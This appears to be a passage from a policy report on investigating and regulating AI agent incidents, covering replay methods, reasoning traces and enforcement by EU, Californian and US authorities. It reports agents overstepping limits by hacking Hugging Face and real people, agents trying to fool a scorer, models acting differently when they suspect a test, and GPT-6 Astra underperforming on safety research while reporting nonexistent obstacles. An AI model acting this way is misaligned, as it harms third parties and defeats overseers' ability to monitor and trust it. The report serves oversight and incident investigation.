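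Those tests used models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, and much better ones have appeared since, so the figures probably understate what is possible now. But METR's trouble with its AI readers in August 2026 suggests that models are still far from reliable at this job. For now, they can help investigators decide where to look first, and a person should then read the steps around the model's answer.

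The definition assumes that the task failed and that a single step was decisive, and a better model would not solve this problem. The agent that keeps returning gloves, for example, completes its task every week. In the Hugging Face attack, one agent started the main board, another found the login details and hundreds more joined in, so people could keep arguing about whose error came first.

METR instead traced how work had passed between the agents. In a random sample of 30, nine had received a task, directly or through other agents, from one especially active coordinator. This is good evidence of the coordinator's influence, but other agents organised most of the break-in, so it would be a mistake to blame the coordinator for it.

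### Rival explanations for the Hugging Face attack

The agents' assignment was to attack practice targets, and Hugging Face was not one of them. METR concluded that stealing the answers to the test, an obvious explanation for the break-in, was not their main motive.

Within hours of setting up the main board, the agents had worked out how to produce correct answers. They held back from submitting them because they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained by a forbidden route. So they spent days looking for ways to fool the scorer, and hoped that data held by Hugging Face would show how it worked. OpenAI was not actually running that check, and the agents could have got full marks by submitting the answers they had.

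METR's explanation fits the evidence better than theft does because it accounts for why agents that already had answers kept going. An outsider who guessed the motive from the target could therefore get it badly wrong.

The test itself contributed to the incident. Its creators estimate that 30–40% of the practice targets are impossible to break into by the permitted route, and the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had usually received one of these. The impossible targets may explain the cheating, but they can't fully explain why so many agents were willing to attack a real company. In their reasoning traces, agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. They joined anyway because they thought it would help the group's research and because they were generally inclined to help their peers.

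An OpenAI researcher suggested that the agents may instead have treated requests on the board as instructions, since OpenAI had trained them to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. The transcripts fit both explanations. Investigators might be able to distinguish them with a replay in which an agent sees the same board with the requests removed but the information left in. If it still joined the attack, obedience to other agents would be a poor explanation. Nobody could run that test because the model had been withdrawn.

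### Changing one condition at a time

In a replay, investigators run the agent again from a saved point. For the forty cases of gloves, they might suspect confusing units or hidden text on the supplier's page, or a wrong figure in the agent's memory. They would replay the order many times unchanged, then many times each with only the units corrected, only the hidden text removed and only the memory cleared. If only removing the text stops the oversized orders, the text was probably an attack. If correcting the units and clearing the memory each stop them, the mistake needed both faults, and fixing either would prevent it.

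The UK institute's incident shows how this method works on a harder question. In that hacking exercise, which involved seven models and reduced safeguards, agents took unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs (8.2%). UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that the exercise had no permitted solution. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had the instructions they needed, so the institute could reject the faulty prompt as a full explanation without replaying any runs.

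It then rebuilt the exercise as a simulation to study the worst case, in which Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project. According to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026), researchers gave the model a standard summary of what it had done so far, then either let it carry on or asked it whether carrying on would be harmful. In other replays, they edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the exercise.

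The edit did not lower the rate of attacks. This rules out the most innocent explanation, that Mythos 5 attacked only because nobody had told it the target was real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) also reports that the model frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. So the model could work out the harm from the information it had. But the question and the attack came in separate replays, so this doesn't prove that the model was considering the harm when it attacked.

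The replays also do not establish that Mythos 5 knew it was attacking a real person. It repeatedly concluded that the people were simulated, which was true in the replays, though its reasons were invalid. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other developers, so a flaw specific to Mythos 5 can't fully explain the behavior.

Anthropic replayed the same incident from one point in the transcript with different models. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*). Each replay started from the same situation, so most of the difference must come from the models. The comparison may slightly favour the other models, because each inherited a plan that Mythos 5 had made and might never have reached that point by itself.

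Replays can also show that similar incidents have different causes. In one of Anthropic's own test incidents, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software registry. Stronger hints that the registry was real made little difference to its actions in replays, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the exercise's fictional target. Opus 4.7 had already identified the company as real but treated it as a permitted target. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. A clearer statement of which targets are permitted would probably help more with Opus 4.7 than with Mythos 5.

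### How many replays are enough

A behaviour that appears in a small share of runs can easily fail to appear in a replay. The formula for seeing no incidents in *n* tasks, (1 − *p*)^*n*, also gives the chance that *n* independent replays all miss it, with *p* as its rate per run. For the UK institute's overall rate of 8.2%, 30 replays would miss it with probability

(1 − 0.082)^30 ≈ 0.077

or about 7.7%. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the investigator needs the smallest *n* for which (1 − 0.082)^*n* is no more than 0.05. That is ln 0.05 / ln 0.918 ≈ 35.01, which rounds up to 36 replays.

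But the overall rate combines very different models. GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions came from a single run, so the other nine runs must have been Mythos 5's.

| Model | Runs with unauthorised actions | Rate | Chance that 30 replays miss it | Replays for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 10 of 122 | 8.2% | 7.7% | 36 |
| Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 20.9% | 0.1% | 13 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 | 2.9% | 42% | 104 |

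The other five models had no such runs in 44, so their true rate as a group could still be as high as about 6.6%. An investigator who replayed GPT-5.6 Sol 36 times because of the overall rate and saw no such runs would have learned very little.

These rates are uncertain. For 10 runs out of 122, the 95% confidence interval is about 4.5% to 14.4%, so the number of replays needed could be between 20 and 66. The runs were also not fully independent. UK AISI found that later agents used accounts and instructions that an earlier one had left behind. Replays that each start with a clean internet might therefore produce a lower rate than the original exercise.

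Testing whether a changed condition makes a difference takes far more runs than seeing the behaviour once. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the behaviour's rate from 8.2% to 4.1%, at the usual 5% significance level, an investigator would need about 535 runs under each condition. Each run in Anthropic's incidents involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, so such a test could be expensive.

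Starting each replay shortly before the harmful decision takes much less compute. From a point where Mythos 5 attacks 83% of the time, about 20 runs under each condition would be enough to detect a halving of that rate. But these replays only measure what the model does once it has reached that point. Most of the 43 Mythos 5 runs included no unauthorised action, so 83% is not the chance that it misbehaves in a hacking exercise.

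### Why a replay may differ from the event

The environment an agent acted in changes after an incident. Websites remove pages and companies cancel stolen passwords. GitHub worked with the UK institute to delete what the agents had left on its site. Investigators also can't repeat an attack on a real person to see what happens, so they have to build a copy of the environment, and anything they leave out might have mattered.

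The model may also be unavailable to investigators. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model involved. That was a sensible way to contain it, but replaying the incident with a similar model would show only what the similar model does. A regulator could ask the developer to keep the original model available for investigators to run offline.

Even an exact copy can behave differently from one run to the next. In another of Anthropic's incidents, an internal research model broke into outside accounts, realised that they were real and stopped. In most replays of the incident, it carried on. The real event was probably milder than Anthropic should have expected, and a report based on it alone would have overstated the model's restraint.

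A model may also suspect that a replay is a test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found that models could tell tests from real use when asked. The environment can also reveal a lot to an agent. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* mentions an agent that identified the institute by name while running in the institute's isolated environment, despite measures to prevent this.

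This suspicion might make a model behave better than usual, because it thinks somebody is watching. It can also make behavior worse, as when Mythos 5 justified attacking its targets on the grounds that they were simulated. In Anthropic's simulated version of the registry incident, two newer models took harmful actions substantially less often than Mythos 5 did, and only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Anthropic is cautious about applying those results to the real world. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK institute disagree about whether newer models behaved better in the UK scenario because of improved training or because they knew they were in a test.

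Nobody knows which way the bias runs in a given case, so an investigator can't simply adjust the numbers for it. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating harmful behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even when the model mentions that it may be in one. That seems right, because Mythos 5 raised the same possibility while it was attacking real people. Good behaviour in a replay deserves less weight, at least when the model has written that it suspects a test.

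### Reasoning traces as evidence of motive

A reasoning trace is often the quickest way to find out what an agent was trying to do. METR could identify the agents' interest in the scorer largely because the agents had written about it at length in their traces. Those traces are fairly credible because the agents wrote openly about deceiving the scorer. Many also wanted to falsify the record of their actions, but METR saw no sign that they wanted to falsify their reasoning.

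Mythos 5's traces were much less reliable. In them, the model repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation, and Anthropic at first accepted this as the reason for the registry incident. The replays undermined that explanation, as did several passages in which the model saw signs that a system was real and noted that its next step would work either way. In the UK institute's replays, according to The Indian Express, every mistake the model made about whether people were real let it continue. Random confusion would also have produced some mistakes that gave it a reason to stop.

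Asking the model afterwards isn't enough to establish what it did or why. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 gave inconsistent answers about whether it might have caused harm, and more readily admitted that it might have when told that no outside observer would see its reply. Anthropic also found weak evidence in the model's internal activity that some of its statements were more confident than its internal state. Such analysis may eventually help investigators check what models write, but it can't yet support a finding by itself.

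Sometimes the trace contains nothing useful. OpenAI's researchers noticed in their own work that GPT-6 Astra was doing poorly on safety research. For example, it abandoned working solutions or reported nonexistent obstacles. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes OpenAI's finding that most of these sessions contained no obvious decision to underperform, and that its monitors had not flagged them.

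OpenAI found the pattern by building matched coding tasks and describing some as safety research and others as work on capabilities. Astra met about 10% of the hidden marking criteria on the tasks described as safety research and about 16% on the others. The comparison shows that the description mattered, but not why. Marcus Williams, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks the model may have found the tasks suspicious but not wanted to refuse them openly, which is a simpler explanation than deliberate sabotage.

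An investigator should therefore use a trace to form an explanation and use the agent's behaviour to test it. If the dental practice's agent wrote that it ordered forty cases because a shortage was coming, the investigator can rerun the agent without the news of a shortage and see whether it still orders forty. If it does, the written reason was probably not the real one.

This approach will matter more if traces become less informative. In December 2026, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that several properties that make it possible to monitor agents are weakening. The institute connects this with the need to stop incidents and to understand afterwards what happened.

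### Causes in training and design

Causes in design are usually easier to confirm than causes in training. UK AISI listed several design causes in its own exercise: open internet access, no monitoring designed to watch runs in real time, faulty prompts, and no instruction to leave real people alone. In Ezell and colleagues' framework, these are system and contextual factors, and an investigator can check each one by reading the settings or changing them in a replay.

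METR wanted investigators to ask whether particular training runs had rewarded the bad behaviour, whether it had emerged suddenly, and whether the developer's planned remedy would deal with the cause. METR estimated that an investigation on this scale could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

To answer such questions about Mythos 5's biased reasoning, Anthropic searched its production models and training data as far back as the Claude 4 series, but found no single root cause. Biased reasoning appeared in some transcripts from reinforcement learning, the stage at which developers reward a model for successful behaviour. It did not become more common as that training went on, which suggests that the training was not directly rewarding it.

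Anthropic also found that adding more training exercises aimed at good conduct reduced biased reasoning in a separate test. This is stronger evidence than a search through old transcripts, because Anthropic changed the training and measured the result. However, a lack of these exercises may not be what caused the behaviour, even though adding them reduced it.

An investigator can often stop before examining how the model was trained. If the dental practice's agent orders the right number of gloves whenever the scaffold shows it the full column heading, the developer knows enough to fix the scaffold. Training matters more when the same behaviour appears in different products, or continues after the developer has fixed every fault in their own design.

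## Restricting an agent, ordering a fix and checking it

Investigators may need months to explain why an agent did something harmful, and the agent may keep doing it in the meantime. A regulator therefore needs measures it can take on partial evidence, as well as stronger ones for companies that don't cooperate.

### Seven steps

The order and the evidence in the table are a proposal, because no existing law sets out these measures in one sequence. The example is the dental purchasing agent, a fictional product sold to the public.

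| Step | For the purchasing agent | Evidence that should justify it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Voluntary questions | Ask the seller whether unapproved orders are continuing | One credible report |
| 2. Compulsory demand for information | Require logs, versions and complaints by a fixed date | Grounds for a preliminary evaluation, or answers that are late, incomplete or at odds with other records |
| 3. Testing by the authority | Run the current version against a copy of a supplier's website | A question that documents can't settle, such as whether the latest update still over-orders |
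| 4. Temporary limits on tools or users | Block payments above £300, or stop the seller from signing up new practices | Good reason to think that serious harm is continuing or could recur, even if nobody knows the cause |
| 5. Withdrawal of a version | Take the faulty version out of service | Repeated failures in that version that a narrower limit would not prevent |
| 6. Penalties | Fine the seller for hiding complaints | Proof that the company broke a legal duty |
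| 7. Court action | Ask a judge to make the seller block payments | The company's refusal to obey an order, or the regulator's lack of power to issue one |

If nothing urgent is at stake, a regulator should start with the mildest step that could answer its question. It should go straight to temporary limits when waiting would do more harm than the limits. If faulty payments cost dental practices £20,000 a day, the practices would lose £600,000 over the course of a 30-day deadline for answering a letter. A limit imposed this early should be narrow and should lapse after perhaps 14 days unless the regulator renews it and gives reasons. Penalties can wait for the full investigation, since a fine does not stop an agent from acting.

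Some US states tried to skip steps after the attack on Hugging Face that arose in OpenAI's internal testing. In August 2026 a coalition of states demanded that OpenAI stop the kind of testing that had led to the attack until it could show it was in control, according to Reuters' *US state launches probe into OpenAI after AI agent hacks Hugging Face* (2026). Florida's attorney general asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from working on frontier models without outside oversight, as Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* reports.

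The states had good reason to hurry, because OpenAI did not notice the attack until well after it was contained. The coalition's demand fits the evidence better than Florida's, which would also restrict work that had no known connection to the incident. But a letter has no legal force by itself, so OpenAI could have ignored it.

### Who can take each step

| Step | EU: high-risk systems | EU: general-purpose models | California | US consumer-protection law |
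|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary questions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Compulsory demand | National authorities can demand documents | AI Office can demand documents and other information | Attorney general can issue a subpoena | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can issue a civil investigative demand |
| Testing | Yes, in some cases | Yes | **No dedicated power** | **No dedicated power** |
| Temporary limits | Yes, if the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights | Can require safeguards or restrict the model | Only through a court | Only through a court or a settlement |
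| Withdrawal | Yes | Yes | Only through a court or a settlement | Through a court, a settlement or an FTC order after a hearing |
| Penalties | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for most breaches | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | Up to $1 million per violation of SB 53; $2,500 under the unfair competition law | Usually only for breaking an earlier order or a specific rule |
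| Court action | Not needed for an order, but the company can appeal | Not needed for an order, but the company can appeal | Attorney general can sue | FTC can sue |

The high-risk column is largely a forecast, because most of the duties to be enforced start in December 2027 or August 2028. The provisions in the column for general-purpose models have been in force since 2 August 2026. Models already on the EU market by 2 August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026).

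Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains how the EU divides oversight of AI. The AI Office, part of the Commission, oversees general-purpose models and any AI system that a company builds on its own model. For those systems it can also inspect premises and interview people. National authorities oversee most other systems. The AI Office would therefore oversee OpenAI's Operator, while a national authority would oversee a purchasing product built on another company's model. If nobody knows whether the model or the scaffold is at fault, the AI Office and a national authority may both have to act. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that this split could delay intervention, and that occasional checks leave regulators poorly equipped to step in while an agent is running.

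The power to test matters because companies don't always volunteer their models. The EU asked for access to Anthropic's Mythos for months before the company agreed in June 2026, according to The Next Web. A Commission spokesperson had told IAPP that once the AI Office's powers began, it would ensure it had access if it needed it. A company that blocks an evaluation can now be fined even if its model turns out to be safe.

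Fines may not help if another government blocks access to a model. The EU's cybersecurity agency, which also tests leading models, once waited months for access, partly because the United States had briefly stopped exports. ZDFheute's *Sorge vor Künstlicher Intelligenz* reports that an EU official conceded this could happen again.

No authority in the table could promptly cap the purchasing agent's payments by its own order. The EU does not class ordering dental supplies as high-risk. The Commission can restrict a model, but not the payment card attached to a product that someone else built on it. The American authorities would need to go to court, reach a settlement or go through a long hearing. The bank that issued the card can block it within minutes, so the most useful first step for a regulator may be to call the bank. No authority can recall a model that people have already downloaded,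 either.

### The EU's inquiry

The EU began with talks, the mildest step. On 31 July 2026, two days before the AI Office gained its powers, Commission officials said they were discussing the recent hacks with OpenAI and Anthropic, as Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. All of those hacks occurred during testing. On 29 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information under the Act, some of them about the safety and security of advanced models.

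The office then found the companies' voluntary accounts of the incidents insufficient and in October asked both for more. It wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any organisation in the EU. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* reports that each company received two requests and replied on 24 November. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. As of 6 December, the Commission had confirmed only that it was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). It has not found a legal breach or imposed a penalty.

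Four months after its first talks with the companies, the EU had not gone beyond the second step in the table. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* notes that it isn't public whether the October letters were simple requests or formal decisions. The difference can matter because the rules for AI systems allow a company to leave a simple request unanswered.

Lawyers also disagree about whether the Act applies at all, since it exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. A Commission official told reporters that the rules do not apply during testing but begin to apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. This reading is awkward, because a developer would learn that it had duties only after its containment had failed. The Commission has a better argument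 in Article 55, which requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce risks from developing them. It can also point out that a few of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model that was already on sale.

ZDFheute estimates that the maximum fine for OpenAI would be slightly under €400 million, based on its 2025 figures. In the same article, an EU official says that Europe's dependence on the United States influences enforcement.

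### California's subpoena and lawsuit

California escalated much faster. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in September 2026 and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of the month. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) extended the inquiry to other cybersecurity incidents and risks involving the company's models. Bonta sued on 16 November, less than seven weeks after serving the subpoena.

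The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the company had engaged constructively and that the suit singled it out for a problem every major developer has (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). Outsiders can't judge who is right without seeing OpenAI's responses to the subpoenas.

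OpenAI's answers to the state were thin, but according to the complaint, the company admitted that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. By October, four developers together had publicly disclosed only about 30 cases. The two figures may use different definitions, and IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that the 80 are not confirmed cyberattacks. Still, the difference is a good argument for requiring developers to answer such questions.

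Bonta's two main claims are that OpenAI broke the state's unfair competition law, partly by misleading people about its safeguards, and that its testing is a public nuisance, a harm to the community at large. Neither claim relies on SB 53. The state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted 80 losses of control against each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000, although the state could argue for a larger count. The orders the state seeks would matter far more to OpenAI. According to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*, they would require the company to monitor its agents and test them in secure environments. The state also wants OpenAI to give up related profits.

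No court has ruled on the claims. The state can't order safeguards itself, so it has gone from step 2 to step 7. A contested case could easily take years.

Other states can issue demands too. In August, the Alabama Attorney General (2026) ordered OpenAI to produce documents under the state's consumer-protection law. The subpoena defined the July intrusion to include every event described in OpenAI's blog post about it, and anything relating to those events. This is sensible because the company can't easily exclude an awkward event by defining the incident more narrowly.

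### The Federal Trade Commission's probe

The FTC, which enforces a federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). It had taken its first steps in the investigation before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*.

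On 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena, for documents about safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* adds that the agency planned to send more to third parties. The demands are the FTC's latest known step, and it has not announced finding a violation.

Consumer law has one advantage over computer-crime law in cases like these, which is that a company can mislead its customers about safety without intending any hack. Fischer and Presta point out that the main US hacking statute requires proof that somebody intentionally gained unauthorised access, which is hard to show when an agent acted without instructions. But most of the organisations the agents broke into were not the developers' customers, so their losses fit consumer law less well than those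 of a dental practice whose own agent overspends.

The FTC also planned to compel testimony from METR, according to Mint's *FTC launches probe into OpenAI, Anthropic over ‘rogue’ AI agents*. METR probably understands the Hugging Face attack better than anyone outside OpenAI. But developers' employees may tell outside evaluators less in future if they expect an enforcement agency to ask the evaluators for that information.

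### What a recall could mean

Under the EU's AI Act, withdrawing a system means stopping it from reaching new customers, while recalling it means getting it back from existing customers or disabling it. A recall of an agent could take several forms.

| Measure | Who can carry it out | Example | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a permission | The deployer, or whoever runs the tool or account | A practice lowers its card limit | The agent may find another route |
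| Change the scaffold | The company that built the agent | The product shows the model full column headings, or asks before paying | Customers who run their own copy must install the update |
| Roll back the model | The company that hosts it | OpenAI withdrew the 2025 update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering | Old faults may return |
| Notify those who built on it | The developer, then each company down the chain | The model's developer warns the product's seller, which warns the practices | The warning stops at the first company that ignores it |

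The company responsible for a fault may not be the best one to contain it. After a coding agent deleted PocketOS's live database, the hosting company Railway made the most useful repair by delaying deletions for 48 hours. The delay protects Railway's customers from any agent that makes the same mistake, whichever model it runs on.

The company that built a product may be unable to roll it back. If a purchasing product relies on a model that another company hosts, its seller can return to an earlier version of the model only while the host still offers it. The scaffold may also depend on features that the earlier version lacked. A regulator should therefore ask for a test of the older combination of model and scaffold before ordering a rollback.

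Notification needs the most preparation because the developer has to know who uses each of its systems. It may have a list of its direct customers but not of those customers' own customers. In the EU, a company that builds on a general-purpose model also has a legal right to complain to the AI Office that the model's developer has broken its duties, for instance by withholding technical documentation.

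None of these measures works well for a model that people have downloaded. The developer can remove it from its website, publish a corrected version and ask hosting platforms to take down copies. But it can't correct or delete copies already on private machines, or modified versions that other people have made. Companies can still limit an agent built on such a model if it uses their services. A supplier can close its account, a bank can block its card and a cloud company can stop renting it a machine.

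### When people depend on the agent

Withdrawing an agent can hurt the people the regulator wants to protect. A dental practice could go back to ordering its own gloves, but the employee who used to do it may have left. Patients could come to harm if a clinic suddenly lost an agent that reorders medicines or moves urgent appointments. Deployers that lose a product without warning may also replace it with a less safe one.

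Requiring a person to approve every action avoids a shutdown, but the staff time can cost more than the errors. In the earlier invented comparison of two product versions, the new version made 375,000 purchases and produced 15 reports of unapproved orders. If each bad order cost £2,000, the reported loss would be £30,000. If approving a purchase took two minutes, approving all of them would take 12,500 hours, worth £187,500 at £15 an hour. Even if customers had reported only one bad order in five, the loss would be £150,000. Requiring approval only for orders far above a practice's usual size would probably prevent most of the loss in a small fraction of the time.

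A regulator should therefore remove only the abilities it must to stop the harm. The purchasing agent, for example, could be barred from making payments but still compare prices. If the regulator has to stop an agent that does essential work, it should first ask deployers how long they need to arrange a substitute, unless leaving the agent running is more dangerous than stopping it. If an agent might disable a hospital's alarms, the regulator could reasonably shut it down without waiting for deployers to answer.

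### Testing the fix

How to test a fix depends on what changed. If the remedy is a £300 card limit, a tester can try to spend £301. One attempt is nearly conclusive if the agent has no other way to pay. If the remedy is a retrained model or a new instruction, the agent may still fail occasionally, so the tester needs enough runs to have a good chance of seeing a failure.

A test of the glove order might include:

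- the original supplier's page, instruction and memory, run first on the faulty version and then on the corrected one;
- the same confusion in other forms, such as packs and pallets, masks instead of gloves, or another supplier;
- ordinary purchases that the agent should complete, including a practice that really does want forty cases.

The faulty version of the agent goes first because if it doesn't fail, the test has not reproduced the problem, and a pass by the corrected version means little. Varying the test shows whether the developer has merely taught the agent to recognise one page, and the regulator should keep some of the variations secret for the same reason. The test includes ordinary purchases because otherwise an agent that refused every order would pass.

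According to National Law Review, the US guidance of October 2026 advises organisations that train or evaluate agents to rebuild the model, scaffold and tool settings from verified copies, then confirm that monitoring, logs, permissions and shutdown controls work before restarting. Replaying the incident can show whether the stronger controls would have caught it. A regulator should also ask whether the model would try the same thing again, because an agent that keeps attempting unapproved orders is still a danger if somebody later loosens the controls.

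The guidance also warns against recovery methods that make misconduct harder to detect. If a developer trains a model against every reasoning trace that mentions evading a limit, the model might learn to stop mentioning the evasion while continuing to do it. A sharp fall in suspicious traces is therefore poor evidence of a fix unless the agent's actions have also improved.

### Deciding in advance what reopens the case

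Tests cover only the situations that someone thought of, so the regulator also has to watch later reports. It should announce its threshold for reopening the case before those reports arrive. Otherwise both sides can argue about whether a few more failures are enough to reopen it, as they might have done over Waymo's school bus fix.

Suppose the corrected purchasing agent will run a million tasks over the next three months. The faulty version produced 15 reports per million tasks and the version before it produced 4. The regulator could decide that nine or more reports will reopen the case. If reports arrive independently, the Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counts of rare events, gives the chance of each kind of mistake:

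- if the fix has brought the rate down to 4 per million, the chance of nine or more reports is about 2%;
- if the fix has done nothing, the chance of eight or fewer is about 4%.

The rule distinguishes a complete fix from a useless one well, but it handles a partial fix badly. If the rate has fallen only to 8 per million, the case would reopen about 41% of the time. The regulator should keep counting after the three months end, because more tasks would make the difference clearer.

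Publicity about the recall can raise the count, so the developer should also repeat its earlier search of the logs for unreported cases. Some events should reopen the case whatever the count, such as a single loss above £5,000 or a payment made without a required approval. The tests should be repeated whenever the agent gets a new model, scaffold or payment tool, since the fix may no longer work.

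GovAI wants the law to require developers to plan their fixes and regulators to follow up on them. A regulator could close a case only once it has a written plan that names the fault, the affected versions, the tests and the threshold for reopening the case. The plan would also help new staff who take over the case.

### Passing on the lessons

Other developers may have the same fault, and some lessons are safe to publish immediately. Anthropic, Google and Meta each had agents that broke into real organisations from test machines with accidental internet access. Advice to check from inside the test machine that it can't reach the internet would have helped any of the three developers, and it wouldn't help an attacker.

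Other lessons would help attackers if published too early. OpenAI's agents escaped through a previously unknown flaw in software that supplied packages to the test environment. Publishing the details before a fix was available would have put other users of that software at risk. The regulator or developer should first tell whoever maintains the software, then the organisations that use it, and publish the technical details once most of them have installed the fix. They need not wait to publish the general lesson that a package server can be a route to the internet.

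Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI already share information privately about weaknesses in their models, threats to those models and dangerous capabilities, including autonomy. They do so under an agreement that FMF members signed in March 2025, which lets recipients use the information only for purposes such as improving safeguards, evaluations or incident plans. The FMF says the scheme led to concrete improvements in its first year but gives no examples that an outsider could check. The company that sells the dental product isn't an FMF member.

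The FMF argues that sharing information should not trigger a duty to report, because companies would then share less. That is fair for a weakness that has harmed nobody. But if an incident already meets a reporting threshold, the company should still have to report it to the regulator, even if it has told its competitors.

According to GovAI, the EU's rules do not require developers to routinely share lessons across the industry. A regulator could fill part of this gap by publishing a notice for each closed case, much as NHTSA publishes recall reports. For the glove orders, the notice could describe the confusion between boxes and cases, the versions affected and the repair, but leave out customers' names and the supplier's login process. The regulator could also give developers its test cases, but it should keep a few unpublished because published ones may end up in the next model's training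 data.
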